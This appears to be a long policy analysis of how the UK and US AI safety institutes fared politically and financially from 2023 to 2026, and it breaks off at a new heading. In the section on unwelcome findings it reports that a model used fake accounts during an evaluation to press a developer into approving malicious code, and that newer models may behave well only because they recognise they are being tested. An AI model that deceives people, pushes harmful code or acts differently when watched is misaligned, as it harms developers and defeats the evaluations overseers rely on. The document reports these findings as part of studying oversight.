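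Government records could settle much of this. The most useful would be the institute's dated test reports on Anthropic's models, compared with the drafts of Lutnick's letter. The testers had influence if the wording or scope of the controls changed after a report arrived, and none if the letter was finished before anyone asked for their results. The papers on lifting the controls would show whether officials relied on the tests of the new safeguards or had already decided to give in.

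The June instruction, if anyone wrote it down, is the first document to look for on the question of control. It would show whether the White House exempted Chinese models and whether it set an end date. Drafts of the Kimi K3 study would show who decided to leave out the names of the American models. A list of finished but unpublished assessments would show how much the halt kept from the public. Burns's personnel file should at least show whether he had started work.

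Democrats who have promised investigations can demand these papers when they take over the committees in January 2027. They will probably get the Commerce Department's papers more easily than the White House's, because presidents often claim a privilege to keep advice inside the White House confidential. If the institute's leaders now do their most important work for White House officials, the records that would show whether they have any influence may be the hardest to get.

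## How the UK institute fared as its sponsors changed, 2023 to 2026

The UK institute has had a calmer time than the American one. Britain had three prime ministers between November 2023 and November 2026: the Conservative Rishi Sunak, followed by Labour's Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. None of them closed the institute, stopped its reports or, as far as outsiders know, forced out its leaders. Yet its legal position was no stronger than the American institute's. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate, or a section of a government department.

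### Why it outlived Sunak

Sunak gave the original taskforce its money, its director and a chair who reported to him. When Starmer took office in July 2024, he could easily have dropped it as his predecessor's project, but his party had a use for it. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. To regulate them, the government would need people who could test their products, and Sunak had already hired those people.

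The promised regulation did not follow. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, began by describing the institute's research, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In summer 2026, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging Labour to keep its promise.

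By then the institute was worth keeping for other reasons. AI companies had promised Sunak early access to their models, and they might not have repeated the promise to a government that had closed its testing body. The staff would have been hard to replace, and at about £66 million a year the institute was cheap by government standards.

The continuity of the British civil service also helped. A new British prime minister replaces ministers and their political advisers but leaves most officials in place, whereas a new American president replaces thousands of officials. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's first director, and Jade Leung were still running the institute's work after the election, and Ian Hogarth, the chair whom Sunak's government appointed, still holds that post. Starmer's ministers therefore dealt with people who already knew the companies and the work.

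Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, counted the institute among the assets that several Conservative and Labour governments had built over three years. They also credited it with the growth of an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people around it. That seems generous, since many of those people would presumably be checking AI systems for business clients even if the government had no testers of its own.

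### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, though he did not need the committee's consent.

Kyle took bias and freedom of speech off the institute's list. He wrote that his department was addressing them in other ways, including through a programme that supports new methods of reducing discrimination by AI systems. The government therefore still supported work on bias, but left it to people who probably lacked the institute's access to unreleased models.

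He also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. And he instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download an open model, and many of the leading Chinese models are open. The institute has since found that recent open models from China were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

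Kyle also told Onwurah that the models themselves might become a danger without anyone misusing them. This kept the loss of human control within the institute's remit, although the word "security" might suggest that it would now study only criminals, terrorists and hostile states. In 2026 the institute gave its most prominent warning, which was about the loss of human control.

The restrictions on the institute's research seem to have been fairly loose in practice. It currently studies how AI could influence people's views, and its staff published a study of persuasion by chatbots in *Science*. A minister who wanted to keep testers away from anything related to speech could have objected to both.

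Kyle's main stated reason for the new name was that it fitted the institute's focus on risks with security implications. He also said it matched what the public expected of such a body, but cited no evidence. There is no sign that the staff asked for the change or resisted it. Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same power over the US institute, but he also told its staff to oppose foreign regulation. Kyle told the testers only what to study, which is easier to reconcile with honest measurement.

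### Burnham takes the institute abroad

British ministers were already using the institute in diplomacy before Burnham took office in July 2026. In May, Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share research and exchange staff, as ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reported. Burnham gave it a larger part. He moved it into the Cabinet Office and gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at the Cabinet table. (At the end of November the institute's website still named the abolished science department as its home, so the move may not have changed much in its daily work.)

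In September Burnham pitched the institute at the United Nations General Assembly for a leading role in AI regulation and safety. Business Standard reported that he wanted Britain to act as an honest broker between other countries and told business leaders he hoped for a "single set of global principles and standards". President Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

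Burnham had more specific plans by 30 November, when he appeared before a committee of senior members of Parliament. Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026), he offered other countries the institute's expertise, and the institute was to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

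This makes the institute more prominent and probably safer while Burnham is in office, but it also gives the testers a stake in a negotiation. Burnham needs American companies to cooperate and would like Trump's agreement. If the institute found that one of those companies was breaking the new standards, which the institute would have helped to write, publishing the finding could upset the talks. Nothing like this seems to have happened yet, but the pressure will grow as the summit approaches.

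### Links to the prime minister

Hogarth's direct access to Sunak helped him hire staff and bring in the security agencies within weeks. His influence could have ended when Sunak left office, but he kept at least some of it, since both later prime ministers retained him as chair. It is unclear whether he had the same access to them.

Leung's two posts created a closer tie, since she could take test results straight to the prime minister. But her work for the prime minister went well beyond risk. When she gave up both posts, Narayan thanked her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and for establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government speeds up the building of data centres. Someone trying to attract AI companies to Britain has a reason to worry about the effects of a damning test result. There is no evidence that this influenced Leung's work at the institute, but outsiders had no way to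 check.

The arrangement also depended heavily on one person. On 23 September, the Cabinet Office announced that Leung would leave both full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. The institute would lose both its chief technology officer and its direct link to the prime minister. The next day, the press reported a serious dispute over the institute's access to American models. Leung stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, a new unit at the centre of government that has little in common with Sunak's taskforce beyond the name.

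Ilott runs that unit, and Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported his appointment in August. So the institute still has two former colleagues close to Burnham who can explain what its results mean. They may also be slow to tell Burnham when the institute gets something wrong.

A former chief AI officer of GCHQ became interim director of the AI Security Institute in September 2025, as Transformer first reported. A director with that background can discuss classified results with the security services and knows which findings they can use. The appointment also risked bringing an intelligence agency's habits of secrecy to a body whose credibility depends partly on publishing, but this does not appear to have happened. The institute has since published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of the trends it saw in two years of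 testing, and it reported on Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026.

Henry de Zoete, the director by September 2026, had been an adviser to Michael Gove, a Conservative education secretary. He later founded a company and invested in technology, then advised Sunak on AI. He knows how a prime minister's office works and what kind of warning gets attention there. His Conservative ties could also give a Labour minister an excuse to dismiss an awkward finding as partisan, but Labour was in office when he became director, so its ministers evidently did not think this much of a problem.

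Prime ministers' advisers can also go on to work for companies that the institute tests. Matt Clifford helped to design Sunak's taskforce and later advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and at first planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford had resigned from ARIA by 7 September, when Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked in its *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether ministers would review the rules on such moves.

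Clifford did not work for the institute at the time, and nothing in either letter suggests that he affected its tests. But few people both understand advanced AI and know the prime minister. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI. If a government excluded everyone with such connections, it would struggle to find anyone who could do the work, so it needs clear rules about shares, future jobs and who may see a company's results.

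### Findings that were unwelcome

The institute has published many findings that AI companies probably did not welcome. In May 2026, Satariano and Mozur reported in *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي* that its staff had found serious vulnerabilities in every leading model they tested. The companies confirm some of this themselves. Transformer noted that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the UK institute had found and none from the US institute.

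The clearest case concerns Claude Mythos 5, which used fake accounts during one of the institute's evaluations to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training might explain it, or the newer models might have realised that they were being evaluated, in which case their good behaviour would be poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere. The institute relies on Anthropic's goodwill, so its public disagreement with the company is a real sign of independence.

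A report that embarrassed a British minister is much harder to find. The best candidate is the letter that de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's chief strategy officer, sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. They wrote that AI companies' use of AI to build their next models had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". They added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also gives their main conclusion, held with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

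The letter was alarming, but Burnham wanted people to read it. It was dated a Sunday, and on the Monday he quoted it to the committee of senior members of Parliament, asked the institute to publish it and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. His office may have asked for the letter, although nobody has said so. Burnham had been prime minister for four months, so a warning about the pace of the technology did not reflect badly on him. The institute does not seem to have published any report criticising his government's own use of AI.

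Its public statements are also closely aligned with the government's. In early September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson answered reporters' questions about a model that Anthropic had withheld. Later that month, an institute spokesperson gave the trade publication ITPro a statement that opened with exactly the same words as one Bloomberg attributed to the British government. This is normal for officials inside a department, but it means the institute's leaders are unlikely to criticise the government's handling of a dispute in which they are involved, whatever they think privately.

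### Models that need Washington's consent

Britain's dependence on the United States became obvious in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. At a hearing on 8 July, Byrne told Narayan that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models, and asked how Britain could reduce the risk.

Narayan described a "ladder of strategic leverage" in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said Britain should first secure enough of the technology it cannot make, then buy from more than one supplier, and finally build its own products in fields where it is strong. His main example was computer chips. This offers little help to a testing body in the short run. Testers who cannot get an unreleased American model cannot use another supplier's model instead, because they need to know what that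 particular model can do.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and gave access only to a set of American organisations. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing a model before release. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider turn to protectionism. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of that report, adds that some officials suspected the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but had no confirmation. Some weeks earlier, the Cabinet Office had reportedly ordered an urgent assessment of the danger of losing access to the newest models.

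Anthropic was unlikely to be retaliating for the institute's recent critical account of Mythos 5's behaviour. It had excluded every foreign organisation, including those that had never criticised it, and it announced that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. Meanwhile, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same week.

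Parliament learned about some of this through an unhappy exchange of letters. Byrne's committee had asked to meet the institute in July, as part of an inquiry into AI and work. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then proposed a date when members would be away. He sent a copy to Narayan. By convention, British officials give evidence to committees on behalf of their ministers, so the institute has no separate duty to report to Parliament. The delay may simply have been poor administration during a change of prime minister. Still, a body that wants allies outside the government would be wise to answer committees faster.

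De Zoete confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Byrne that month, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He said the institute was in daily contact with Anthropic, and he blamed nobody. But he put on record that a long-standing arrangement had failed to give the institute access to a model it would normally have tested.

A few weeks later, on 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to hold new models back from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official explained that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House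 wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

If that is accurate, the policy need not shut Britain out. American testers may have examined Astra first and then raised no objection to British tests. The request was also for a delay, and a government understandably wants to check a powerful new hacking tool before foreigners get it. But even a short delay matters when companies release models within weeks of finishing them. British testers who receive a model after its launch can still warn hospitals and banks about it, but they can no longer get the company to fix a fault before the public starts using it.

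On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of advanced models. WAM (2026), the Emirati state news agency, reported that this followed work with AI developers "and the US Government", which suggests that American officials had some say in the matter. Narayan apparently did not explain what they had agreed to, whether the agreement covered future models, or whether the institute had finally received Mythos 5.1. He also did not claim that the tests had started before the models' release.

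No British law could force the White House to let an American company share a model. The dispute may also have made the institute less independent of its own sponsor. If the institute needs Burnham to negotiate its access with Trump, it depends on Burnham more than it did when Anthropic alone decided whether to grant access.

### Survival and independence

The institute's survival shows mainly that each prime minister found it useful. It gave Sunak a claim to world leadership in AI safety. The Record reported that ministers under Starmer cited its evaluation of Mythos when they wrote to businesses about cyber risks in April 2026. It gives Burnham evidence for his warnings and something to offer other countries. Kyle changed its remit and Burnham changed its department, apparently without resistance.

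The institute's usefulness to ministers can still protect its independence to some extent. It is useful partly because security experts and foreign governments trust its findings, and they would trust those findings less if ministers were known to suppress bad news. A prime minister who understands this has a reason to leave the testers alone, though that reason weakens when a particular finding would harm him more than the loss of trust would.

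The Manchester Compact could test the institute's independence. Suppose that in October 2027, a month before Burnham hosts the G20 leaders, the institute finds that a large American company is breaking a central promise of the agreement. Burnham would probably prefer to hear about it privately and have the report come out after the summit. If the institute published on its normal timetable, and a year later still had its director, budget and remit, that would be good evidence of independence. If the report appeared only in December, outsiders would need to know when the staff had finished it, so the institute could start now to print a completion date on everything it publishes.

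## How control of the budget shapes independence

In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million. The US institute was still getting the $10 million a year that Congress had first allowed it in 2024. Each government could use the budget to decide how much testing its institute could afford, without changing the institute's mandate. A sponsor can renew the money one year at a time, cap it, lend it, limit salaries or threaten closure. Companies can also offer free goods or services, which may make a public body depend on the firms it is supposed to check.

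### Ten million dollars, one year at a time

The US institute received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop. (US fiscal years start on 1 October of the previous year.) The money is an earmark, an instruction to spend part of a larger budget on a named purpose. The 2026 wording, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, requires NIST, the institute's host, to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, with "up to" $10 million of its AI effort going through the institute.

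Congress set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but only a maximum for the institute. If the Commerce Department gave the institute $4 million and spent the rest on other AI research at NIST, it could argue that it had complied. The use of maximums may also explain why Rob Reich said in March 2025 that Congress had never funded the institute. If the earlier sums were also ceilings within NIST's budget, Congress had allowed NIST to spend part of that budget on the institute without adding money for it.

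The same spending law gives the institute some protection. Agencies must warn Congress 45 days before cutting jobs, and they need approval from the appropriations committees before taking money from any programme listed in the report that accompanies the law. Lawyers could argue over whether this rule covers a programme with a spending ceiling but no minimum. Still, a Secretary who wanted to deprive the institute of money would at least risk a dispute with the committees that write his department's budget.

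The yearly budget timetable causes trouble even when nobody is hostile. Congress passed the 2026 funding in January, more than three months into the fiscal year and after a record-breaking government shutdown. By late 2026 the government was operating under a temporary spending law due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws usually continue the previous year's spending, so a director can pay existing staff but would be unwise to promise a new team two years of work.

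The institute could also lose money if Congress cuts the budget of its host, NIST. In April 2026, members of the House asked the appropriations committees to fully fund NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). In May, the House committee considered a bill that would instead cut NIST by about $160 million, to around $1 billion (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related*, 2026). NIST's total for 2026 was $1.85 billion, so the $1 billion presumably covers only its main research account, which probably pays for the institute. If so, the cut would leave the institute's managers competing with older laboratories for a smaller sum.

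### A loan that has to be repaid

Transformer estimated the institute's 2026 funding at about $15 million. That includes the $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that the institute is spreading over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies modernise their technology, and is probably the $10 million that Paul Winfree complained about in 2024.

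A loan can reach a new office faster than an appropriation, and Congress doesn't have to vote on the particular project. But a testing body earns no revenue, so any repayment will presumably come out of a later NIST budget. The institute also cannot safely create permanent jobs with two years of borrowed money. When the loan runs out, the institute's funding will fall by a third unless Congress or the department replaces the money.

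A second loan from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) may not be available. FedScoop's *TMF wants to fund AI, faster permitting tech projects* reported in summer 2026 that the fund had about $200 million left and that its authority to make new investments would end on 30 September unless Congress acted.

### Why the bill stayed at $20 million

H.R. 9363, the bill that would establish the institute in law, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. That would double the institute's regular funding if Congress appropriated the full amount.

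The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. At the committee's vote in June, he offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know exactly how much the institute needed, but that the figure should be clearer by the time the bill reached the full House, Roll Call reported. The committee's Republican chairman also favoured a higher figure, and its senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

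Transformer's sources gave a different reason. They said a procedural rule stopped bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, $20 million in this case, and blocked larger amendments before they were formally introduced. The two accounts can be reconciled. The chairman also said the committee should not authorize the institute in a way that would "undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte may have offered an amendment he knew he would have to withdraw, so that colleagues could put their support on record. In that case, he was unsure about the amount, but he withdrew the amendment because of the ceiling.

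On this evidence, the low figure was not a punishment for the institute's findings. Nobody in either account objected to its work.

### The job cuts of February 2025

The institute came closest to closure a month after President Trump returned to office. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described press reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted people on probation, who are usually in their first year and are the easiest for the government to dismiss. The institute was little more than a year old, so most of its staff were on probation.

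This rule would have removed nearly all of the institute's staff without anyone deciding to close it. The reports do not suggest that the administration chose the method because of the institute's findings. Howard Lutnick, who became Commerce Secretary that week, had just praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing.

By March the institute had escaped the dismissals taking place across the government. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* attributed this to objections from Congress, general support in the technology industry and the staff's technical skills. Elon Musk, whose cost-cutting team was behind many of the dismissals, also owned xAI, which had signed a testing agreement with the institute under President Biden. Neither side had announced the agreement. Musk therefore had influence over the jobs of people who might test his company's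 models. There is no evidence that he used this influence to help xAI, but the staff almost certainly knew he had it.

Industry support helped to save the institute, which also complicates its independence. If testers need the goodwill of AI companies to keep their jobs as well as to get access to models, they have two reasons to avoid conflict with them.

### What Britain promised, and for how long

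The UK institute's budget is much larger and covers a longer period. The government's Spending Review of June 2025 provided its £240 million as part of £2 billion for a wider AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The science department that then housed the institute (DSIT) published a breakdown that October. DSIT (2025) lists £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, which ended in March 2026, and then £60 million a year until 2029/30. Those last four years add up to the £240 million, so the £66 million is additional.

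Press accounts often fail to distinguish the institute's multi-year funding from its annual budget. Mint, for example, reports that the institute received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. Readers could easily take the first figure for one year's funding or expect the second to continue. The plan was to cut the annual budget by 9%, to £60 million, and hold it there for four years, which accounts for the £240 million. If prices rise by 2% a year, the final year's £60 million will buy about as much as £56.5 million would in the first. According to a footnote in DSIT's plan, the money is meant to "maintain current operations", although the institute will presumably have more models to test and harder tests to run.

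A four-year plan also does not guarantee funding. DSIT called its figures a guide and kept the freedom to move money away from work that was not delivering results. Parliament still approves government spending each year, though a government with a majority can normally count on its consent. The institute's managers can plan further ahead than their American counterparts mainly because British ministers and MPs, by custom, rarely reopen these settlements halfway through.

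HM Treasury announced the additional £120 million on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget confirmed it a few days later, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reported. The Treasury's announcement does not state what period the money covers, although it says that £23 million for an institute studying the economics of AI covers three years. If the £120 million also covered three years, it would raise the UK institute's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year. Over four years, the increase would be £30 million a year.

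| Money | Amount | Period | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US yearly earmark | $10 million a year | Fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | For 2026 at least, a ceiling within NIST's AI budget |
| US technology loan | $10 million in all | Two years, including 2026 | Repayable |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Not yet law, and Congress would still have to appropriate it |
| UK budget for 2025/26 | £66 million | One year | None specific to the institute |
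| UK Spending Review | £240 million in all | 2026/27 to 2029/30, at £60 million a year | A guide that ministers may change |
| UK Budget of October 2026 | £120 million in all | Not announced | Testing, research and technical standards |

### Nine times the money, or six

Published comparisons of the two institutes differ because they count different things. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, £66 million is about $88 million. This is nearly nine times the $10 million that Congress provides, the comparison suggested by Mint's coverage, but about six times the $15 million total that includes this year's part of the loan. Transformer's "almost six times" fits the second calculation.

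Even a ratio of six is slightly out of date. The UK institute's planned budget for 2026/27 is £60 million, or about $80 million, which is 5.4 times $15 million. The gap will widen again when the loan ends and the £120 million starts to arrive. If the UK institute had £100 million a year and the US institute only its $10 million, the ratio would be more than 13.

The gap in staff is smaller than the gap in funding. The US institute has about 30 people, while the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff alone. Transformer put the UK institute's total staff at more than three times that of the US institute. With six times the money and a little over three times the people, the UK institute has nearly twice as much to spend per person, and presumably spends some of it on computing power and outside research. Evaluating an advanced model can require thousands of runs, so the computing budget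 may limit how thoroughly a small team can examine it.

None of these ratios measures independence. On $10 million a year, the US institute could have published every report it finished. The White House halted the institute's assessments by instruction in June 2026, partway through a year that Congress had already funded.

### Pay, and where testers work next

A larger budget won't help much if the government cannot pay enough to attract the right people. NIST had this problem before it had an AI institute. A 2023 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NIST was struggling to attract specialists partly because of its pay, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate*.

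The short "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios favours would bring in skills that the government could not otherwise afford. But many testers would soon be looking for another job, quite possibly at a company whose model they had just examined. This gives them a reason to soften criticism in their reports, even if no employer asks them to. Higher permanent salaries would reduce the pressure. So would requiring testers to wait some months before joining a company they have tested, though this would put off some recruits.

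Borrowed staff, such as Reich, are a gift in kind. A university like Stanford seems a fairly harmless donor, but an AI company that lent engineers to the government body testing its models would be a more worrying one, even if the engineers were excellent.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment is the best-known case of a legislature closing its own advisory body. Congress created it by statute in 1972 to study technical questions for its committees. A board with equal numbers from both parties and both chambers oversaw it. By the 1990s, the office cost a little over $20 million a year, a very small sum by the standards of Congress.

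Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising a smaller government, and wanted to start by cutting Congress's own budget. They gave the Office of Technology Assessment only enough money to shut down, and it closed in September 1995. Its critics said its studies took too long and repeated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also thought it biased, partly because its reports in the 1980s had questioned whether President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles could work. It is unclear how much this resentment mattered, since the office had defenders in both parties and a Congress looking for symbolic savings might have closed it anyway.

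Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office still exists in law. It has a mandate but no board members, and it could reopen if Congress funded it. In 2019 House appropriators proposed $6 million to do so, but the final spending law left it out. Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office expanded its own technology assessments, which restored part of the office's work.

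A statute alone is not enough to protect an AI safety institute. Even if H.R. 9363 passed, Congress could close the centre by leaving its funding out of a spending bill. That bill would still need the support of both chambers and the president's signature, but leaving out the funding would be easier than repealing the statute, because members vote on spending bills as a whole and few would reject one over $20 million.

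The office's dependence on a divided legislature may also have shaped its advice. Its reports set out options but usually did not recommend one, perhaps to avoid offending the members who funded it. This was also a sensible way to serve committees whose members wanted different policies. The reports' technical findings could still be blunt, as those on missile defence were.

### JASON and the value of a second customer

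JASON is a group of academic scientists, many of them physicists, who have advised the US government since about 1960, mostly on defence. Members choose new members, hold security clearances and spend part of each summer on studies that agencies request. No statute established the group, and it works through a contract held by MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government.

In March 2019 the Pentagon's research office told MITRE to wind up JASON's work within about a month. The department said it expected to need only one study, so a contract for many was poor value. Jim Cooper, a Democratic congressman, made the decision public at a hearing in April. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons and also used JASON's studies, then provided a short contract to keep the group going. Another part of the Pentagon later took over the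 long-term arrangement.

There is no good public evidence that the research office acted because of a particular finding. Its explanation may be true, but other agencies clearly still wanted the studies, and ending the whole contract was a drastic step if the office only wanted to buy fewer of them.

In 2002 the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, stopped sponsoring JASON after the group refused to accept new members the agency had proposed. DARPA had no formal control over appointments and was using its money to influence them. JASON survived because another Pentagon office was willing to fund it.

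JASON had less legal protection than the Office of Technology Assessment but outlived it, because it had more than one customer. An AI safety institute could partly copy this. If the energy and health departments also paid the US institute for tests, the Commerce Department could not end all of the institute's work by withholding one budget. However, customers would have more influence over which subjects the institute studied. JASON mostly answers questions that agencies bring to it, so an agency that doesn't want to know something can choose not to ask about it.

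### The letter to the Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity with its own trustees, so a minister cannot change its mandate by announcement. But it relies heavily on public money. In 2024 the Conservative government doubled its investment in the institute to £100 million. The new £50 million, spread over five years, was for work on health, the environment and sustainability, and defence and security, according to *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*.

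In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute that defence and national security should become its main work. He also wanted leaders with a suitable background, and warned that the government could review the institute's long-term funding the following year. Months earlier, Kyle had directly changed what the AI Security Institute worked on, because it was part of his department. He had no such power over the Turing, so he used the possible loss of funding to press for change.

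He largely got what he wanted. The Turing agreed to step up its defence and security work. In August, some of its staff complained to the Charity Commission and warned that the threat to funding could cause the institute to collapse. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave. The institute made defence and national security central to its plans and closed, finished or passed on many projects that did not fit, while keeping some work on health and the environment.

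Kyle's letter was not the only cause, since the Turing had been cutting projects and reorganising before he wrote, and dozens of its staff had already declared no confidence in its leaders. Supporters of closer political control could also fairly argue that an elected minister may decide what public research money is for. But of the three conflicts, this one shows most clearly how money can change what a body studies. Researchers had to abandon projects on fairness or public health, though they did not have to change any results.

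### Credits from the companies under test

The British Budget of October 2026 also raised the question of dependence on industry. It included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in model credits, which are allowances for free use of their AI models. HM Treasury described the offer as "a vote of confidence" in British leadership. *Budget Bytes* (2026), published by the British technology trade body techUK, refers to "credits and access".

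If the companies provided the full £200 million in credits, their contribution would nominally be worth twice the public money for the lab and more than three years of the AI Security Institute's budget under the 2025 plan. The credits may cost the companies much less than that, because they set the prices of their own models. The lab also can't spend the credits on salaries, microscopes or a competitor's model.

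How much the credits from OpenAI and Anthropic matter to the lab's independence depends on what the lab does. If it uses the models to search hospital data for signs of a new disease, it is a customer receiving a very large discount. The main risk then is that its scientists build their systems around the two companies' products and can't afford to switch when the credits run out. The credits matter more if the lab also examines whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, because the companies would then be supporting research into the dangers of their own products. Eastern Eye reported that the lab was to identify risks, including those from increasingly powerful AI systems, but that the government had not yet given further details of the lab's remit and operations.

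American health agencies have had trouble with private gifts. The National Football League allegedly tried to influence who would carry out a study of brain disease that it was funding through the National Institutes of Health's foundation. Coca-Cola gave money for research on diet and obesity to the foundation that supports the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Federation of American Scientists, which recounts both cases, wants Congress to create a foundation that could raise private money for NIST. It proposed that the foundation name all its donors, make them disclose any interest in a project and give them no say in decisions about it.

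These rules would help in Britain but not be enough. A cash donor has less influence once the money is in the bank, but a company that provides credits still controls the model. It can update the model, withdraw it or restrict what users may ask it, and biological questions are among those that companies restrict most. The US government could also interfere. In September the White House asked both companies to delay British tests of new models, and the lab can't use its credits on a model it isn't allowed to use.

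One argument for accepting the offer is that the lab will need advanced models, and at normal prices it might have to spend much of its £100 million on them. The AI Security Institute already depends on companies for access but has published findings that they disliked. Accepting credits need not stop the lab from publishing criticism if the agreement covers a fixed period, allows the lab to publish without the companies' consent and lets it spend public money on rival models. The government could publish the agreement to show that it had secured these terms.

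Companies can also help a testing body's budget less directly, by asking the government to increase it. techUK had asked for more money for the AI Security Institute, and welcomed the £120 million as a win. This is a weaker tie than credits, because the money comes from taxpayers and the industry cannot take it back. techUK's support suggests that technology companies see the institute as useful to them, perhaps because its tests make AI safer or make it look safer.

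### Whether money changed the findings

No public evidence shows that testers at either institute changed a conclusion to protect their budget. The best evidence that they did not comes from Britain, where the institute criticised the behaviour of Anthropic's model in 2026 and received its largest budget increase soon afterwards. But the institute was criticising a company, and the government sets its budget. The institute has not published a finding that embarrassed British ministers, so no case shows how such a finding would affect its budget.

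Money has had a clearer effect on how much these bodies do. An institute with 30 people cannot examine every important model in depth, and when a company allows only a few weeks for testing, a short-staffed institute may leave some dangers unexamined. Suppose the US institute can afford to test a model for cyberattack skills or for help with biological weapons, but not both. A report that finds only modest cyberattack skills would be accurate but could still leave readers too confident that the model is safe.

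Whoever controls the budget can also choose the research subject, as happened at the Turing, and this may affect findings more than it first appears. If a government pays only for research on foreign attackers, even honest testers will give it little reason to worry about its own use of AI.

Bias in the findings themselves would be easiest to detect where a funder has a stake in a particular result and outsiders can repeat the test. The biosecurity lab could offer such a case if it compares models from its donors, OpenAI and Anthropic, with models from companies that gave it nothing. Other scientists should then be able to check whether it judged its donors' models more leniently.

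## What happens when advisers lose the trust of senior officials

A minister who stops trusting a testing institute can stop asking for its advice. This is easier than cutting its budget, and people outside the government may not notice for months. Because no statute can make a minister trust them, advisers depend on a few senior people believing that they are competent, discreet and not working for somebody else.

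### What trust gives an adviser

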